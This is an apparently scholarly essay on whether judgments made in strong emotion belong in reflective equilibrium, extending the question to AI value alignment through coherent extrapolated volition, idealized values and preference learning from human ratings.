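Leaving out judgments made in strong emotion would draw on something like Greene and Singer's debunking argument. Singer has used that argument to criticize reflective equilibrium for giving considered judgments a central role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies from Folke Tersman. We could redefine considered judgments to leave out those that evolved emotions have distorted. Or we could let the judgments in and treat Singer's argument as a background theory, which might lead us to revise them. The second option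 seems much better, because it requires Singer's argument to be more credible than the judgments we would give up, while the first assumes that it is.

Filtering out judgments made with strong aversion would also remove far too much. Rawls's example of a judgment that people never expect to withdraw is Abraham Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is. Daniels uses the judgment that it is wrong to inflict gratuitous pain. Most people feel strongly about both. Rawls wanted to keep judgments that people make with confidence, and excluding whatever they feel strongly about would remove many of the judgments they are most confident in.

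### Emotion inside the method

Some philosophers object even to the modest filter. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum proposed *perceptive equilibrium*, in which a person's perceptions of particular situations, including their feelings about them, must fit with one another and with the person's principles. Her main example is Lambert Strether in Henry James's novel *The Ambassadors*. Strether goes to Paris to bring a young man home to the family business, and comes to doubt the rules he arrived with. He is often bewildered and hesitant, so many of his judgments would fail Rawls's conditions, but Nussbaum thinks his bewilderment shows how closely he is paying attention.

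*What if Kant Had Had a Cognitive Theory of the Emotions?* explains that Nussbaum regards emotions as judgments about the value of things outside us, which can be mistaken like other judgments. If she is right, excluding emotions from reflective equilibrium means excluding part of what people think is valuable. In *The Role of Emotions in the Capabilities Approach*, Sacco finds that Nussbaum also relies on compassion to justify her political theory, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

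In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), Michael DePaul argued that coherence is not enough, because a sheltered person might have a perfectly coherent moral outlook. He held that people also need formative experiences, such as friendship, loss or reading a great novel, to refine their capacity to judge. For example, a medical student might believe that doctors should always tell patients everything at once, and then sit with his grandmother while a doctor does this to her. Nobody has given him a new argument, but he may now see that the timing of the news can be cruel.

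DePaul's point is partly compatible with Rawls's filter. The filter would exclude the student's judgment at the bedside but include his judgment a month later, which would reflect what he learned there. The harder problem is that experience can also make people worse. A soldier may come home callous, and a skilful novelist can make readers despise the wrong characters. We need some way to tell whether an experience has refined or corrupted someone's judgment, and we can't just ask the people affected, since they may judge confidently either way.

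Catherine Elgin has a different reason for including emotional judgments. In *Considered Judgment* (1996), she argued that the opinions people start with have a presumption in their favour. They can be wrong, but nobody should give them up without a reason. On this view, Ana's judgment that her brother had no right to sell the house starts with some support, even if she made it in a rage. Her rage may be a reason to doubt the judgment, but someone would have to explain why.

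Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) make the most direct criticism of the filter in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*. Like Jaggar, they think emotions can alert people to injustices, and they add that people may overlook or repress those injustices when calm. Suppose Ana has to be furious before it occurs to her that her brother has never consulted her about anything. If she waits until she is calm to judge him, she may lose this thought as well as her plan never to speak to him again.

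Rechnitzer and Schmidt also point out that people can correct a mistaken judgment through reflective equilibrium only if they include that judgment in the process. A man who is frightened whenever teenagers gather outside his house may think the police should move them on. If he sets this judgment aside because he was frightened, he may arrive at admirable principles about young people and public space but still call the police the next evening. David Lewis thought there is no real equilibrium if our theories disagree with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

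### What can be said for the filter

The simplest defence of leaving out judgments made in strong emotion is that people already discount their own. They apologize for things they said when they were upset, and explain that they did not mean them. Leaving such judgments out also loses little if the person can reconsider the question later. If Ana still thinks in a month that her brother should have told her, she can include that judgment then.

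A bad judgment may also shape the principles that people later use to assess it. Suppose a woman whose house has just been burgled thinks the police should search every home in the street. If she uses this judgment to choose her principles, she may decide that safety always matters more than privacy. If she later uses that principle to assess the search, she will conclude that it would have been justified. It might be easier to leave the judgment out than to notice afterwards how much depends on it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge a similar risk, allowing that a filter may be useful when time is short because a biased judgment could send people in the wrong direction and leave them no time to recover.

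These are good reasons to ask the question again on another day, but weaker reasons to ignore the original answer. The woman could write down both her frightened judgment and her calm one, and look for what explains the difference. When she was frightened, she may have forgotten how much she would hate the police going through her own cupboards. Or she may since have forgotten how frightening burglary is, which matters if she is deciding how seriously to take it. The second possibility is realistic, because the research on empathy gaps described earlier suggests that calm people are poor at imagining what they would want in other states.

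Calm people can also make bad judgments. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could calmly and confidently believe that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that this belief would be very unlikely to survive a wide reflective equilibrium, because so many arguments and other judgments count against it. But if the later steps can remove a belief that bad, they can probably remove most of the bad judgments people make when upset.

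Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that a filter against judgments made in strong emotion needs its own justification. We would have to consider judgments of all kinds and show that those made in a calm mood hold up better. That might be true for some subjects and not others, so the filter can't be a fixed part of the method.

### Giving emotional judgments less weight

A compromise is to admit emotional judgments but give them less weight. In the trolley example, suppose an ordinary judgment has weight 1, a judgment that comes with strong aversion has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and a principle's score is the total weight of the judgments it fits. "Minimize deaths" then scores 1, and "do not use a person as a means" scores 1 + 2*w*.

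If nothing else matters, the second principle wins unless *w* is exactly 0, which is equivalent to applying the filter. But people also value simplicity. If "minimize deaths" gets a bonus of 0.5 for being simpler, it wins whenever *w* is below 0.25. So in this example, a small discount doesn't change which principle wins, while a large one has the same effect as leaving the judgments out.

The result also depends on whether the two aversions are separate evidence. If both come from the same horror of killing with one's own hands, counting them once would be fairer. "Do not use a person as a means" would then score 1 + *w*, and "minimize deaths" would win whenever *w* is below 0.5. Elgin argues that several weakly supported commitments can together outweigh a strong one, but this is much less plausible if a single mistake could explain them all.

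Nobody has a scale for measuring these weights, and a single discount for all emotions would be crude anyway. Ana's anger, for example, deserves more weight on whether her brother deceived her than on what he did with the money. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's version is more flexible because they would treat someone's being upset as one consideration among others when deciding which judgments to revise.

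With this flexibility, people could give little weight to any emotion that conflicts with a principle they like. The safeguard suggested earlier for ideal observers would also help here. People should decide how far to trust an emotion, and say why, before they work out which principle that decision favors. With this safeguard, giving emotional judgments less weight seems better than filtering them out, at least when there is time to examine them.

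### Filtering what a language model learns

The same question arises for people who build artificial intelligence. A *language model* is an AI system that first learns from an enormous amount of text, which people wrote in all kinds of moods. Its developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this process already resembles wide reflective equilibrium and that developers should bring it closer to that method.

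| Part of the method | What Brophy compares it to |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The raw text, including its prejudices and falsehoods |
| Filter and considered judgments | Model answers that people have written or selected, and people's rankings of a system's answers |
| Principles | The system's learned patterns of behaviour, and written principles for it to follow |
| Background theories | Ethical theories, law, psychology and the developer's guidelines |
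| Adjustment | Repeated testing, criticism and retraining |

Some developers write down a set of principles called a *constitution*, which a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. In 2025, Brophy objected mainly that such principles were often fixed, so a bad answer could change the model but not the constitution. In reflective equilibrium, judgments can also change principles. Suppose a constitution tells a model to stay neutral in family disputes, and people find its replies to the recently bereaved heartless. Brophy would require the developers to consider whether the principle was wrong.

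Brophy says the filter should remove judgments that result from haste, duress, self-interest, coercion or errors in thinking. His example of a judgment before filtering is that it is wrong to push a person off a bridge, but that judgment would pass his filter if the person making it took their time and had nothing to gain. Brophy relies on background theories to challenge judgments that have passed, such as a theory of how the wording of a question affects people's answers.

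The comparison is weakest at the filter, because Rawls's conditions concern the circumstances in which someone judges, and text from the internet rarely records these. A ranking shows which answer a person preferred, but not whether they were frightened at the time. Developers see only the text, so they might be tempted to filter by tone instead. In a collection of posts about evictions, for example, the landlords might write politely while the tenants are furious. Removing the angry posts would leave mostly the landlords' opinions. But by Rawls's conditions, both sides' judgments about their own disputes would be suspect, because the landlords have as much to gain as the tenants.

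A calm tone can be misleading in a model's answers too. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks that language models could help people reach reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. But he warns that a model may seem calm and wise only because its training favoured the restrained vocabulary of institutions, and that it may produce a polished compromise where people really disagree. A reader could mistake such an answer for a considered judgment.

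Brophy does not think language models have feelings. He suggests that this lack limits their ability to simulate empathy but may protect them from some kinds of partiality. He would include information about emotions among the background theories, and he thinks an emotion-detecting component might help a system notice grief when someone asks about the end of a relative's life. But he worries that users would mistake such a system's sympathetic tone for understanding. On his account, the designers reflect and revise, not the model, so the filter concerns the emotions of the people whose judgments the designers use.

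### Debunked values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what debunking arguments imply for the values people should give AI systems. They do not assume any of these arguments succeed. Even a doubtful argument can reasonably make people less confident in a value.

The simplest response to debunking arguments is to drop the values they discredit. But the arguments might instead change how much weight each value should have. They could even add values to consider, because people who lose confidence in their own moral views have to take seriously some views they used to dismiss.

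Debunking arguments might also affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that if an AI is meant to act on the combined preferences of many people, designers might exclude individuals whose preferences come mostly from discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. They note that the arguments can also favor inclusion, by discrediting a prejudice that had led people to exclude someone. Excluding people is much more drastic than Rawls's request that they wait until they are calm. In 1951, Rawls warned against ideologies that define competent judges by race or class, and he required any test of competence to be connected with coming to know something. Designers who wanted to exclude people for having the wrong attachments would need to meet that requirement.

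Dale and Saad describe how a filter could reject too much. An AI might learn to reject the belief that only human beings matter, on the ground that it comes from a tendency to favour one's own group. It might then use the same reasoning to reject "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family". Ana's love for her brother would be an obvious candidate for rejection.

Designers probably could not prevent this by keeping debunking arguments out of the training data. Dale and Saad expect the premises to be scattered throughout any large collection of text, and a capable system might work out the arguments itself. So even if designers admitted judgments that depend on love or grief, the system might later discard them.

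They advise building systems that err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, and whose mistakes people can correct. This is because responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. The advice favours keeping emotional judgments when their reliability is unclear. It also means keeping some prejudices for longer, so it depends heavily on people still being able to correct the system.

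Dale and Saad suggest that a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism, deontology and common-sense morality, could help. The parliament would act only if most or all members agreed, so if an argument misled one member, the parliament would usually do nothing. To test this, they propose giving the members invented evidence that discredits the origin of the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and the test would succeed if at least one voted against.

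They admit that the approach suits only situations in which it is safe to do nothing for a while, and the trolley case is not one. A parliament that needed unanimity would not push anyone, because the deontologist would object. The principle "do not use a person as a means" also forbids pushing. Requiring agreement before acting therefore favors principles that forbid actions, so it is not neutral between the two principles, though it may be sensible for a powerful machine.

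### What each view would put in

Someone who wants to remove emotions and someone who thinks emotions are part of valuing could agree on much of what should go into reflective equilibrium, whether a person or a team of AI designers is using it. They might treat Ana's judgments as follows.

| Possible input | Removing emotions | Emotions as part of valuing |
|---|---|---|
| "I never want to speak to him again", said in a rage | Leave it out | Leave it out for now, or admit it at a low weight as a sign of how much he matters to her |
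| "He should have told me", said calmly a month later | Admit it if she would still think so without her attachment to him or the house | Admit it |
| "It would be terrible to lose my brother" | Leave it out, or treat it as a fact about her psychology | Admit it as one of the judgments that principles have to fit |
| "Treat like cases alike" | Admit it | Admit it, but let judgments about particular people challenge it |

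The main disagreement is about the calm judgments in the second and third rows. A supporter of the constitutive view can accept Rawls's filter, because it only means waiting until Ana is calm, but they cannot accept a filter that removes every judgment that depends on a feeling. That would leave facts, logic and perhaps a few abstract principles, which might not be enough for Ana to decide whether to make peace. Someone who wants to remove emotions could reply that reason supplies the missing goals. They would then have to show which goals it supplies, and the trolley example suggests that the filter itself might determine the answer.

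Designers could start without settling this dispute by running the process twice, once with the judgments that a filter would exclude and once without them. If both runs produce the same principles, the filter makes no difference. If the principles differ, as they probably would in the trolley case, the designers will know which results depend on the filter and can ask people to accept or reject it for the reasons given.

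## What would an AI built to follow our idealized wishes do with our emotions?

Designers who use reflective equilibrium have to decide which of people's judgments to include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wanted to leave most of that decision to the AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act on whatever they would largely agree on.

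He didn't want programmers to write a list of good values instead, because any list would leave something out. He thought human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI given perfect copies of ten would ignore the rest. His example was the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but take away their liberty. An AI built only to prevent distress might also end grief, even for people who wanted to grieve.

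### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky distinguished a person's *volition* from their decision. In his example, Fred picks box A over box B because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

In harder cases, the AI would find someone's volition by building a model of their mind, changing the model, and predicting what the changed person would want. Yudkowsky described the changes in four clauses, which might apply to Ana as follows.

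| Clause | What changes in the model | What might happen to Ana's anger |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | The person has more true information | She learns that the money paid for their mother's care, and stops being angry about greed |
| "Thought faster" | The person has more time to think and reasons better | She realizes that she minds the secrecy more than the sale |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | The person's traits move towards those they want to have | Her anger weakens if she wishes she were more forgiving |
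| "Had grown up farther together" | People spend more time living and talking with one another | She hears her brother's side, and he hears hers |

The AI would do this for everyone and look for wishes that converge. Where wishes diverged, it would leave people's options open. Two further clauses require the AI to extrapolate, and to interpret the results, as people would wish.

Yudkowsky also suggested three measures of how far to trust a result, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Ana's would have a lot of spread if forgiving her brother depended on how one conversation went. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict themselves. Ana's are muddled if she would hang up on her brother if he phoned, but would be hurt if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual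 person. Ana would readily agree that her brother was not greedy once she knew about the care bills, so that is a short distance. She might need years of thought to agree that she should forgive him, which is a medium distance. At a long distance, she would find her extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

Spread, muddle and distance give the AI less reason to act on a wish, but they weaken reasons for doing something more than reasons against doing it. Yudkowsky thought that if our distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. By the same reasoning, if our distant selves would give up grief for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason for the AI to take grief away from us now.

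### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's main example of an emotion that should not count is Fred's hatred of a man called Steve. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that this reason is a rationalization and that his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in such beings. It then predicts what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and finds that Fred would be horrified by his earlier plan.

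Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation weakens Fred's disposition to hate, which goes further than correcting his beliefs or discounting a passing state. This is justified because Fred himself wants to be rid of his hatred.

The test is therefore whether a person endorses an emotion, regardless of how calm they are. The AI would weaken Fred's hatred even if he had calmly planned the murder for years. But if he were furious about a real injustice and wanted to remain someone who gets furious at injustice, the clause about becoming the people we wish to be would give the AI no reason to make him less angry.

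A person may also endorse a change only in the moment. On the night she learns about the sale, Ana might sincerely wish that she had never loved her brother. An AI that acted on this wish would delete her love because of her rage. Yudkowsky's description of Fred suggests that an AI could avoid this mistake by checking whether a wish to change would last as the person learned more and grew older, as Fred's would and Ana's probably would not.

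Fred consistently wanted to lose his hatred while he still felt it, and that is much stronger evidence than his predicted horror at it afterward. If Ana lost her love for her brother, she might also be glad it was gone, because she would no longer have the feeling that made it seem worth keeping. If people's approval after a change were enough to justify it, we could justify almost any change that also altered their standards.

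Sometimes self-knowledge is enough to change a person's mind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting out of goodness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind without anyone having to weaken the bitterness first.

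### Why strong feelings count for more

When combining people's extrapolated wishes, Yudkowsky's AI would give more weight to those that people supported with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". He did not want it to distrust strong emotion in general. Under this weighting, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

This is consistent with his treatment of Fred, whose hatred is strong, because the strength of a feeling matters only once the AI knows what a person would want after extrapolation. After extrapolation, Fred would not want to kill Steve, so the intensity of his hatred adds no weight. Ana's love for her brother would add weight to a wish to make peace, if she would still have both the love and the wish after extrapolation.

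Later in the same document, Yudkowsky doubted the detailed rules for weighing wishes and reclassified them as possible features of a good future rather than essential parts of the starting procedure. He worried that rules requiring compromise would be hard to remove, even if people would want better ones. But his description of coherence still included the general idea that the strength of a wish matters.

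He also considered a simpler approach, in which the AI would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that somebody has to decide that compassion is good and hatred is bad. People already make that judgment when they wish to be better, so he wanted the AI to extrapolate it rather than have programmers make it in advance. This avoids the difficulty of choosing an ideal observer's emotions, but only if people wish to be more compassionate.

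### People who want to keep their hatred or grief

Suppose Marta hates the man who murdered her son and thinks she owes it to her son to hate him. She might forgive the man after learning about his life, or after many years of thought. But if she would still hate him and still want to, the procedure gives the AI no reason to remove her hatred. Her case differs from Fred's only in what she wishes to be like.

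The AI would not necessarily hurt the murderer, because Marta's wish would have to cohere with other people's, including his. Yudkowsky thought hatred would usually fail this test because people's hatreds oppose each other. He wrote that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes would cancel out, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes would add up.

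This argument works for feuds between groups of similar strength, but not for a large majority that hates a small minority. The minority's opposition might not cancel the majority's wishes, particularly if the majority endorsed its hatred as loyalty or justice. Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which 80% of people remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to program in a list of rights to prevent it, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and decide whether the AI should go ahead.

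Grief is easier to accommodate because one person's grief rarely requires anything bad to happen to someone else. If Ana would still want to grieve for her mother after extrapolation, the AI should count that wish. A Stoic who regards grief as a mistake might wish to be free of it, and the AI should count his wish too. The AI could treat their grief differently because it would not apply a single ideal observer's view of grief to both.

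Endorsement may still be a poor guide when people have learned to be ashamed of a harmless feeling. A man whose family taught him that loving other men is wicked may sincerely wish to lose that love, just as Fred wishes to lose his hatred. Knowing more might remove the man's shame, and the AI would then keep his love. But if the shame were more persistent than the love, the procedure would favour the shame. Yudkowsky's wish to avoid imposing values makes this hard to rule out, because programmers who said the shame ought to go, whatever the man would think of it, would have to decide for themselves that his love is harmless.

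### Goetz's problem: value or error?

In *Human errors, human values*, Goetz argues that trying to give an AI human values is pointless until we have a general procedure for telling values from errors. He mentions two computer scientists who wrote a program that, like most people, would not push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. They thought they had shown how a computer could make moral decisions, but Goetz thinks they had crippled a reasoning system by copying a human mistake.

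Goetz's better example compares the desire to punish with the desire for sex. People want to punish criminals even when there is a cheaper and painless way to prevent crime. Many of Goetz's readers called this an error, because the desire presumably evolved to reduce crime and we can now do that more effectively by other means. By the same reasoning, we ought to erase the desire for sex, because it evolved for reproduction and people can now reproduce more efficiently by other means.

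Yudkowsky has a good answer to this comparison. Most people who learn why sexual desire evolved still want to keep it, while some who learn why they want revenge would be glad to lose that desire. The AI can treat the two desires differently because people would, so it needs no general theory of which evolved desires are mistakes. A desire to punish could therefore be an error in one person and a value in another.

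Goetz would probably not accept this, because he thinks people first need to agree that only utilitarian ethics are valid. That agreement would give the AI a clear standard, but it would also decide in advance much of what the extrapolation was supposed to find out. One commenter suggests looking for inconsistencies instead. If people judged a runaway trolley differently from a runaway subway car, we could call the inconsistency an error. But the trolley and footbridge cases differ in several ways, and people disagree about whether any of those differences matter. The commenter accepts that we have to choose which similarities override which intuitions.

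Goetz's problem therefore returns in a different form. Someone has to specify the conditions under which a person's endorsement counts, and a different choice may turn an error into a value. (Stuart Armstrong has since given a related problem a mathematical form.)

### Checking what an emotion claims

Wentworth (2025), in *Generalized Hangriness*, suggests a practical way to sort out some of these cases. People who are "hangry" are angry because they are hungry. Other people seem inconsiderate to them until they eat, and then the anger no longer seems justified. Wentworth thinks other emotions can work the same way. An emotion involves a claim that may be true or false, and even a false claim can give the person useful information about something else, such as their hunger.

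For example, Wentworth might be angry at someone for sending repeated messages while he is working, and his anger makes them seem inconsiderate. That impression is probably wrong if he never told them he was busy, and probably right if he has told them many times. He also imagines being furious about a badly documented piece of software after three hours of work. The software may be fairly bad, but the strength of his anger is mostly a sign that he is tired.

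An AI could use this approach on Fred before considering what sort of person he wants to be. In his hatred, Fred sees Steve as a danger to others. If Steve is harmless, the clause about knowing more may be enough to change Fred's mind. If Steve does hurt people, Fred has discovered something important, even though he hates Steve for other reasons, and the AI should not discard the warning along with the hatred.

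The strength of Ana's fury might also be a sign of something unrelated to her brother. She may be so angry partly because she has hardly slept since the funeral, and weakening her anger would not make her less exhausted. A commenter on Wentworth's post makes the related point that, for people who suppress their feelings, what upsets them when they are hungry may also bother them at other times, when they are better at ignoring it.

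Another commenter complains that Wentworth concentrates on negative emotions, although happy people can be just as mistaken. Wentworth gives some positive examples, such as excitement about a show that turns out to be boring. But the complaint matters for idealization, because an AI that checked only anger, fear and grief would make people more cheerful without necessarily making them better informed. The AI should check Ana's relief at a friendly message from her brother as carefully as it checks her fury.

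Wentworth's method works best when there is a fact to check, such as whether the show was boring or whether a program works. Once Ana knows everything about her mother's death, it is much less clear what would show that her grief is true or false. This is especially hard for idealizing subjectivists, who have no independent truth about her loss to check her grief against.

### Which idealized self?

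In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson think that Yudkowsky's proposal inherits, to some extent, the problems Sobel found in theories about a fully informed adviser. For example, an AI might get different answers if it extrapolated Ana's wishes at thirty than if it extrapolated them at sixty.

However, philosophers use ideal advisers to say what makes something good for a person and need a theory that is right in every case, while Yudkowsky's AI only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for people. Muehlhauser and Williamson therefore suggest a *parliament* of selves. The AI would predict many versions of Ana, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It would let these versions vote and make trades, so no single one would have to experience every life.

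A parliament could represent emotions more fairly than a single calm judge. It might include an Ana from the week of the funeral, an Ana who had been estranged from her brother for ten years, and an Ana who had made peace with him. No member would have to imagine all the others' feelings. But somebody has to choose the members, and Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of the possible Anas had gone mad, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad".

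The rules for failed negotiations matter too. In a 2023 addition to Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in parliaments where a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if there is no deal. Suppose 99% of the members would create a future worth 1 to each of them, while 1% are spiteful and would create a hell worth −100 to each of the others. Without a deal, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the spiteful members everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. A small minority who endorse their hatred could thus control the whole outcome. The same could happen within one person's parliament if one of a hundred possible Anas were bitter enough to want the others to suffer.

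*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises a deeper problem. People's true values aren't stored in a separate part of their minds, so an AI can't hold those values fixed while it improves everything else. Their values are supposed to be whatever the idealization produces. Different procedures may produce different selves, and Carlsmith doubts that any of them is privileged. For example, you might learn that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn you from an altruist into an egoist. An idealized self that has read the novel will think it revealed something important, while one that hasn't may regard it as brainwashing.

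Full information can't settle this, because both selves may know exactly what reading the novel would do to them. It also can't settle which mood to judge in. Carlsmith asks why we should prefer "a cool hour, instead of a hot one" if there is no independent truth about value that calm people are better at finding. This is a problem for anyone who treats calm as an obvious part of idealization, and it is much harder to answer than Sobel's objections. Muehlhauser and Williamson can accept an inaccurate method for finding Ana's values, but if no idealized version of Ana has more authority than the others, there may be no right answer for the method to approximate.

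### Extrapolating people as they wish

Yudkowsky would reply that people should have a say in how the AI extrapolates them. The AI would ask whether Fred wants a given desire included before asking what his extrapolated self wants. If he would rather the AI go by what he wants when he is calm, it should do so. If Ana wants her angriest moments to count, the AI should not decide for her that calm is better.

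But people can be undecided about this too. Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Many theories would idealize her by removing the first desire because of the second. Carlsmith points out that both are desires, and asks why a desire about another desire should take priority. The same question applies to Fred. His wish to stop hating seems to deserve priority partly because it is lasting and fits his other beliefs, and perhaps partly because we agree with it. If our agreement doesn't count, a lasting wish to become more hateful should get the same priority.

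Asking Fred's idealized self to choose the procedure risks being circular, because we would first need a procedure to idealize him. Yudkowsky recognized this risk and argued that we can't ask what "wisdom" would mean to a wiser person unless we already know what would make someone wiser. But we can ask what it would mean to someone who knew more and thought faster, then use their answer to extrapolate them further.

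This gives the AI a starting point, but different starting points may lead to different results. Programmers would choose the starting point, and Yudkowsky accepted that their choice could have a huge effect. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, where Yudkowsky insists that good programmers would not directly give an AI their personal values, the economist Robin Hanson replies that a preference for a certain procedure is still a preference. Yudkowsky answers that someone who divides a pie fairly also acts on a value, but is not behaving like someone who takes the whole pie. That is a reasonable defence of including everybody, but a weaker defence of a choice between consulting people when they are calm and when they are emotional, since either option could include everybody.

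Carlsmith still thinks idealized selves can be useful. If nearly all of someone's possible idealized selves would reject a plan, that person has a strong reason to avoid it. Where the selves disagree, he thinks the actual person has to choose, and partly creates their own values by choosing. An AI could respect this by acting only where the selves agreed. For example, if nearly every idealized Ana would want to know why her brother kept the sale secret, the AI could help her find out. If they disagreed about whether to forgive him, it could leave the decision to her. Arbital recommends something similar for humanity as a whole. If people would agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

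### Momentary and considered wishes in Claude's constitution

Yudkowsky meant his procedure for an AI that could predict human minds in great detail, and Arbital describes it as too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. Today's language models still have to deal with the difference between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay on idealized values, is one of its lead authors.

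Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and the final goals behind their request. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. For example, if a user says they have to fix some code or their boss will fire them, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it.

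Suppose that on the night Ana learns about the sale, she asks Claude to help her write a letter cutting off her brother. Her immediate desire is the letter, but her final goal may be to make him understand how much he hurt her. Following this guidance, Claude could write the letter, point out that it doesn't mention the secrecy, and ask whether she wants to send it tonight. Respect for her autonomy would be a reason not to refuse on the grounds that a calmer Ana might regret the letter.

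Yudkowsky set a similar limit for people who want to help their friends. He thought they should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting one another's volition and too eager to interfere for somebody's "own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allowed his imagined AI to go further because he expected it to predict volition much better. A language model that knows Ana only from one angry message is in a worse position than most of her friends to predict what she would want.

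Askell and colleagues also use an example about emotions to explain why they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They worry that if they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. In its summary of the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when it is uncertain about what is right.

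But Askell and colleagues want Claude to prioritize not undermining people's ability to correct AI systems, even when it is confident in its own ethical reasoning, because training is imperfect and may have given it mistaken views or harmful values. For example, it could have learned to treat every angry wish as a bias, or every one as what the person really wants.

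## Can an AI that learns preferences tell an emotional value from a bias?

An AI could pick up either habit because most preference learning ignores the mood people are in when they choose. *Preference learning* means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. To train a language model this way, developers commonly ask people which of two answers to the same question is better. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, that predicts these judgments. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

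The usual formula connecting rewards to choices is:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Under the formula, people choose each answer half the time if the rewards are equal. They choose a 88% of the time if its reward is 2 units higher, and 98% of the time if it is 4 units higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes the general rule behind the formula, *Boltzmann rationality*, which says that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip.

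The formula has no term for the rater's emotional state. Suppose a rater usually prefers a gentle reply but prefers a harsh one just after a quarrel. The formula treats her harsh choices as random errors, although anger shifts her choices in a predictable direction.

### Three explanations of Ana's letters

Suppose Ana's brother keeps writing to her, and an AI assistant that handles her post learns from what she does. She refuses his letters 88% of the time when she is angry and 12% of the time when she is calm, and otherwise replies. By the formula, she acts as if refusing were 2 units better than replying when she is angry, and 2 units worse when she is calm. At least three explanations fit these numbers equally well.

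| Explanation | What is better for Ana | What her mood does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger misleads her | Replying, by 2 units | Anger adds 4 units towards refusing, as an error | Keep the letters until she is calm |
| Her values change | Replying by 2 when calm, refusing by 2 when angry | Changes what she values | Follow her present mood, or choose which mood to serve |
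| Calm misleads her | Refusing, by 2 units | Calm adds 4 units towards replying, as an error | Warn her when she is about to reply |

The third explanation is a real possibility because, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out, calm people may repress injustices. Ana might reply when she is calm because quarrels exhaust her, and admit only when she is angry that her brother has never treated her as an equal.

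Watching Ana refuse more letters would not help the assistant choose between the three explanations, because they all predict the same percentages. Measuring her anger would help it predict when she will refuse, but not choose between the explanations, because they make the same predictions about that too. When calm, Ana might say that she wasn't herself last night. This supports the first explanation only if the assistant assumes that she understands herself better when calm, and the third explanation also predicts that she would say it.

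Ignoring Ana's mood makes the problem worse. If the assistant pools equal numbers of angry and calm choices, it finds that she refuses 50% of the letters, and the formula implies that she is indifferent. In fact, she always strongly prefers one option or the other, depending on her mood.

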